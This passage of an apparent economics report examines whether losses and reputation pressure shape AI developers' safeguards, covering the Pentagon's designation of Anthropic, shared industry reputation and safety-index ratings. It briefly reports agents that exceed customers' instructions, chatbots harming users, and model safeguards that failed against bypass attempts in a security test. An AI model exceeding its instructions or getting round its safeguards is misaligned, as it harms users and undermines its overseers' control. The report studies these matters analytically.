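A share-price reaction to a particular incident would be better evidence, but OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic has had them for less than a month. Alphabet's shares have traded for years, but the effect of an accident at Google DeepMind on their price would be hard to separate from the effects of Alphabet's much larger businesses. Before Anthropic listed, news of slower growth in its third quarter cut its expected value by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz's estimate from prediction markets, where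 people bet on future events.

Analysts' methods may explain why safety has little effect on the price. PitchBook gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 in June 2026, using five measures: revenue quality (25% of the score); capital efficiency, governance and the durability of its competitive advantage (20% each); and independence in compute (15%). It did not score safety separately. If a better safety record raised the governance score by one point, the total would rise by only 0.2.

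Warnings of catastrophe did not keep investors away from Anthropic either. Its listing in November raised a record sum. Risks fill nearly a third of the company's 335-page filing, although the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

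Investors could believe the warning and still act this way. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raises the question of how a prospectus should describe such a risk. Selling Anthropic's shares and buying a supermarket's would not protect an investor, who would lose everything either way if AI ended civilisation. The judgment-proof problem applies again to less extreme accidents. Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion has a 1% chance of an accident that would bankrupt it and do $10 trillion of harm to others. The risk should lower its value by $14 billion, but the expected harm to others is $100 billion.

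Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants a second prospectus that covers the risks to people other than investors. It would give regulators and customers better information, but shareholders would still have little financial reason to act on harm they do not pay for.

### The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic

The Pentagon dispute shows that a safeguard can also damage a company's reputation. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that Claude would not be used in the two ways it opposed, while the department wanted Claude for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated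 it a supply-chain risk. That label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

The department made two designations under separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for defence work, unless the full court reverses the decision.

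The majority in the Washington case thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national-security functions, according to the opinion quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On this reasoning, a developer's power to enforce limits on its model is a security risk. The department has a serious argument, because a military needs software that will work in a crisis, and elected governments usually decide how to use lawful weapons. But it could have bought from another supplier without giving Anthropic a label that also affects other companies' choices.

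The full value of the lost contract equals only about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the company warned investors of wider damage, including "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. It said customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) reports a similar warning about Anthropic's business partners. Sales to defence contractors may have suffered, but total revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation.

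A shortage of cash does not explain why OpenAI accepted the work either. The contract was worth at most $200 million, which would cover less than two days of the company's expected cash burn in 2026. Good relations with the government were probably worth more to OpenAI than the fee.

Anthropic expects its safety views to cause further trouble. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible consequences the company described to investors: investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company also warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could face antitrust scrutiny. These partners supply money, computing power or chips, so political retaliation could affect a developer's funding. Anthropic says it will continue its advocacy anyway.

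The same administration also asked OpenAI to stagger a release because of security concerns. These two cases suggest that a government may welcome safeguards against hackers but punish developers for safeguards that restrict its own use of a model.

### The shared-reputation problem

An accident at one AI developer can also damage its rivals' reputations. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which hurt the whole US nuclear industry. Each developer bears only part of the damage an accident could do to the industry's reputation, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

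Suppose an accident at any one of four developers would cost each of the four $250 million in lost business. Suppose also, as in the earlier example of Shavell's model, that a developer that spends x million dollars on care has an accident risk of 0.1/(1 + x).

| | Each considers only its own loss | Each considers all four companies' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care per developer | $4 million | $9 million |
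| Accident risk per developer | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one accident | 7.8% | 3.9% |

If one developer alone raised its spending to $9 million, the chance of at least one accident would fall only from 7.8% to 6.8%. That developer would pay for all the extra care but share the benefit with three rivals. All these figures exclude harm to the public, which would justify spending even more.

AI developers already seem to share a reputation. After OpenAI's failures in 2026, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation that also covered Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* describes politicians in both main US parties campaigning against AI, and voters who dislike AI may not distinguish between the companies that make it. In 1985, the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that drug and car recalls also reduced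 competitors' share prices.

But when users can tell developers apart, a careful company may gain from a rival's mistake, as Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did from anger at ChatGPT. Competition then rewards safeguards. This is less likely after a catastrophe, when a frightened government might restrict every developer before anyone has established which precautions failed.

Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them misjudges a danger. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would release such a model. This is a form of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides the outcome for everyone.

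US nuclear companies responded to Three Mile Island by setting up a body to inspect one another's plants. For AI, Trout prefers a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. Because each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, each would have a financial reason to demand inspections of its rivals. Trout doubts that such an insurer would form without a legal requirement.

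### Which harms reputation discourages

Studies of corporate misconduct support the distinction between harm to a company's business partners and harm to outsiders. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin reported in 2008 that US companies caught misstating their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. Fraud makes investors and customers less willing to deal with a company. But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that environmental violations, which mostly harm people who are not the polluter's customers, reduced companies' market value by about the amount of the legal penalties, leaving little sign of any reputational loss.

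The evidence from AI developers is thinner but follows much the same pattern.

| Harm or failure | Do buyers feel it? | Can outsiders trace it? | Likely pressure from reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, or agents that exceed a customer's instructions | Yes | Usually | Strong |
| Psychological harm to a user | Some users and their families do | Sometimes, through chat records | Moderate |
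| A break-in at another company | Rarely | Yes, if someone discloses it | Weak from customers, stronger from governments |
| Help with a biological weapon | Not until an attack | Often not | Weak, and shared with rivals |
| Cuts to research on future risks | No | No | Almost none |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a failure that would have affected customers. A developer trying to raise money has an especially strong reason to prevent such failures, because investors watch its customers. It has much less reason to protect research if neither customers nor investors would notice its loss.

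Like the states' lawsuits, concern for reputation can discourage honesty, because a company that hid an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in might keep its good name. Rules requiring every developer to report serious incidents would reduce the advantage of staying silent and help buyers and officials tell a careful developer from one that has merely disclosed less.

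## Comparing developers that lose money with those that do not

If losses weaken safeguards, the developers that lose the most money should have the weakest safeguards. Two independent ratings allow a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the overall conduct of nine developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the written promises of twelve companies.

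### How the ratings are made

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It believes competition may reward profits over safety, and hopes to counter this by making companies' practices easy to compare. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, from company documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them, counting each area equally.

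This method heavily rewards disclosure. Information sharing counts as much as current harms, and one of its ten indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese startup Z.ai answered the 2026 survey and took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more evidence of good practice. The institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and cannot verify what companies report.

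The governance grade also depends partly on whether a developer's legal structure puts safety before profit. Such a structure may protect a developer from financial pressure, but having one does not show that the protection worked.

Stelling and colleagues scored the companies for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more credit for a firm promise than for a statement that a company "may consider" something. The highest score was 34%, although a company that copied its peers' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. They did not score whether companies keep their promises. xAI, for example, broke one when it released its Grok 4 model without the test results its framework had committed it to share.

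### The ratings beside the finances

Alphabet made a profit of more than $100 billion in 2025, and Meta made about $60 billion. Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud belongs to a group that made a profit of about $17 billion in the year to March 2025, while Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) lost about 3 billion yuan ($410 million) in 2024, more than nine times its revenue.

| Developer | Does it or its parent make money? | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Grade for current harms | SaferAI score for written commitments |
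|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit in the second | C+ (2.66) | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | No, large operating losses | C (2.28) | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Alphabet | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | D− | 21% |
| Z.ai | No | D− (0.88) | C− | No framework to score |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes, through Alibaba | D− (0.87) | C− | No framework to score |
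| xAI | No, but its parent SpaceX can fund it | F (0.65) | F | 16% |

(The index's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but its text calls the same score a C+.)

Meta and Google are profitable, but they do not score higher than Anthropic and OpenAI on either rating. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are only about one step apart on the index's letter scale, and they have the same grade for current harms, the area closest to measuring results. In a practical test reported in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model held up against attempts to bypass them, while those of Google and xAI models did not. Google could easily have paid for stronger safeguards, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain why its own were weak.

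The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI fits the prediction better, since OpenAI loses far more and scores lower. But Anthropic already had the higher grade in 2024, when its finances were worse. The Information reported that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash that year, when its revenue was below $1 billion. OpenAI lost $2.37 for each dollar of revenue in the same year. Cash use and losses are different measures, but Anthropic was probably still the more dependent of the two on outside money.

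Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud come closest to a controlled comparison because they work under the same government and neither has published a safety framework. Z.ai is a startup with heavy losses, while Alibaba Cloud has a rich parent company, yet their scores differ by only 0.01. This is evidence against losses having a large effect, although both scores are so low that losses could hardly have reduced them further.

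### Why seven companies cannot settle it

The three companies with profits or a profitable parent have an average score of 1.40, and the other four average 1.62. If the financial labels were shuffled at random among the seven companies, the profitable group would do at least this badly in 14 of the 35 possible arrangements (40%). Even a perfect result, with every profitable company ahead of every loss-making one, would occur by chance in one of the 35.

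Reclassifying or adding a single company would also change the averages. Anthropic was having a profitable quarter when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so it could reasonably go in the group that does not lose money. xAI loses money but has a parent that can cover its losses. Mistral, a French startup that presumably also loses money, came last in the index with 0.33 and is missing from the table.

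| Grouping | Average of profitable or well-backed companies | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table of ratings | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| Anthropic counted as profitable | 1.72 | 1.27 |
| xAI counted as well-backed | 1.21 | 1.94 |
| Mistral added as loss-making | 1.40 | 1.36 |

A reader could cite the second row as evidence that losses weaken safeguards, or the third as evidence of the opposite.

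The comparison is equally unclear in SaferAI's larger group. The six profitable companies (Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Naver) have an average score of 17%, and the five startups that lose money, or very probably do (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Magic and Cohere), average 20%. But the median score is 18% for the profitable companies and 16% for the startups. Startups hold the top two places and two of the bottom three. These comparisons exclude G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third, because its accounts are not public and SaferAI helped write the framework it later scored.

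The companies are not independent of one another. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. If one developer's safeguards spread to its rivals, comparing the companies will understate the effect of whatever led the first developer to adopt those safeguards.

### What else differs between the companies

The founders' aims may explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind lead the index despite their very different finances. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and DeepMind's founders asked Google for an ethics board when they sold their company in 2014. But a founder's concern about safety does not guarantee a good grade. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter calling for a six-month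 pause in training the most powerful models. He set up xAI in the same month as the letter, and it now has an F.

Developers also differ in their customers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, while Meta's chatbots reach hundreds of millions of people, including teenagers, through its social networks. Reviewers marked Meta down for harm to children and OpenAI for the death of Adam Raine. A developer that sells mainly to businesses has fewer chances to cause such harm, whether or not it makes money.

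Some companies also let anyone download their models, which makes safeguards easier to remove. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that these open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how models behave as agents. Both profitable and loss-making companies have released such models, among them Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral.

After allowing for all this, little difference remains that losses could explain. But with at least four other explanations, seven companies are too few to detect a moderate effect, even if there is one.

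### Each company compared with itself

Following one company over time controls for lasting differences between companies, such as their founders' aims. The index began in late 2024, when Anthropic received a C and no other company scored above a D+, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

| Edition | OpenAI's rating | OpenAI's finances | Anthropic's rating | Anthropic's finances |
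|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | D+ or lower | Lost $2.37 per dollar of revenue in 2024 | C | Used up $5.6 billion in 2024 |
| July 2025 | 2.10 | Lost $1.60 per dollar of revenue over 2025 | 2.64 | Operating loss in every quarter of 2025 |
| December 2025 | 2.31 | As above | 2.67 | Less than 70 cents of revenue per dollar of compute |
| July 2026 | 2.28 | Adjusted loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter | 2.66 | Operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter |

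The two most recent editions are the most useful because the companies' finances diverged between them. Anthropic went from heavy losses to a profit, while OpenAI's quarterly loss rose to roughly double its 2025 average. The Future of Life Institute put Anthropic 0.36 points ahead of OpenAI in December 2025 and 0.38 points ahead in July 2026. If losses had a strong and rapid effect on safeguards, the gap should have widened much more.

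But the index may be too imprecise to detect a change. If one of seven experts graded a company a full letter lower in every area, the company's overall score would fall by 0.14, several times more than either company's score changed. The panel gained a member between these editions, and the institute added two indicators. The index could easily miss an effect of about a tenth, like those in studies of injuries and pollution.

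The grades can also fail to reflect a safeguard that a developer has publicly weakened. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose to a B−, from the C+ that the Future of Life Institute had given it in December. The reviewers also judged how detailed each framework was, and Anthropic's was the most detailed.

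That retreat was part of a wider pattern. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this happened before governments had set up a durable alternative. Two of the four companies depended on investors, but the other two had vast profits to draw on, so dependence on investors cannot be a necessary cause. Some of the new policies explicitly make a company's restraint depend on what its competitors do, which is the clearest evidence in the ratings for rivalry as a cause.

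Transparency has likewise declined at both rich and loss-making companies. Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025 among the six developers that Stanford researchers score every year (Stanford University, 2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also gave Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Competitors could use these details, which would explain why companies in different financial positions withhold them.

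Two other companies' ratings changed in ways that their finances do not explain. Meta rose from an F in 2024 to a D+ in 2026 and was highly profitable throughout. xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 between the last two editions, although it had gained a wealthy parent company in February 2026. It had also stopped answering the survey, and people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of others, including minors.

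Incidents may explain part of OpenAI's improvement. Between July and December 2025, the Raine family sued OpenAI, the company introduced parental controls, and its score from the Future of Life Institute rose from 2.10 to 2.31. Ratings published twice a year cannot show whether developers change their safeguards in response to rivals' releases, which come every few weeks. The July 2026 edition also predates OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, its pause in training and its difficulty in raising money. The next edition will therefore be a better test of OpenAI under financial strain, though readers will have to separate the effects of that strain from those of the break-in.

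### Legal minimum standards

New laws should make developers more alike in what they publish. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires them to give EU officials a framework. As the deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks, regardless of their finances.

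The quality of these frameworks has not yet converged. Among the five US developers, grades for safety frameworks ranged from D+ to C+ in December 2025 and from D to B− in July 2026. Mistral came last in the index even though it is based in the EU. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blames a lack of regulation for the industry's poor grades. The existing rules are light. Stelling and colleagues explain that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. OpenAI earned that much every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

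A legal minimum also makes the effect of losses harder to see, because a developer's rating may stay the same while the developer spends less on work that the law doesn't cover.
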